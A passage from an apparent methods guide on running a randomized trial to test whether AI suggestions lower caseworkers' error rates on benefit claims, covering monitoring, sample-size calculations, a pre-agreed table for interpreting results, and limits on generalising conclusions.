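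5. *Record the other outcomes.* For the same claims, the office counts false alarms, introduced errors, minutes of work and days until payment. It also works out how many errors the AI would have left if its suggested decisions had taken effect automatically, and how often each group was right when the AI was wrong.

6. *Keep checking after adoption.* The office re-examines 500 random claims every quarter. If it finds 20 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.6% to 6.1%, so it should look at the whole year's results as well as each quarter's. It tests each new model version silently before using it, and once a year switches the AI off for a few randomly chosen caseworkers.

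By the formulas above, detecting a fall from 6% to 4% takes about 1,860 independent claims per group. An ICC of 0.005 with 120 claims per caseworker gives a design effect of 1.6, which raises the sample to about 3,000 per group. At 45 minutes per claim, the 6,000 re-examinations would take about 4,500 hours, nearly three people's work for a year. This office could not reliably detect a fall from 6% to 5% even if it re-examined every claim, because it has too few caseworkers.

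Before the trial, the office also agrees on how it will interpret each possible result. The table shows an example of each, with confidence intervals that allow for clustering.

| Result | Wrong claims, second look | Wrong claims, AI | Change in error rate (95% confidence interval) | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 180 | 120 | −2.0 points (−3.4 to −0.6) | Serious errors no more common with AI |
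| Shift | 180 | 177 | −0.1 points (−1.6 to +1.4) | One kind of error clearly rises, such as underpayments from 60 to 117, while overpayments fall from 120 to 60 |
| No useful effect | 180 | 177 | −0.1 points (−1.6 to +1.4) | No clear change in the kinds of error or their severity |
| Inconclusive | 180 | 150 | −1.0 point (−2.5 to +0.5) | None |

"No useful effect" means the interval includes zero but excludes the two-point fall the office was looking for. If the interval includes both zero and a two-point fall, the result is inconclusive, and the office would need more caseworkers or another year to settle it. An interval entirely above zero means the AI raised the error rate.

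The result also counts as a shift if total errors fall but serious errors clearly rise, and the office then has to apply the harm weights it chose before the trial. If serious errors are slightly more common with AI but the difference could be chance, the office treats the result as inconclusive, because 6,000 claims are too few to measure such rare errors well.

If the trial shows a reduction, the office can say that this version of the software, used by its caseworkers for nine months, left two fewer wrong claims in every hundred than a second look of the same length. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends limiting conclusions to the people, task, comparison and period studied. Another office with different claims, or the same office with next year's version, would need new evidence.
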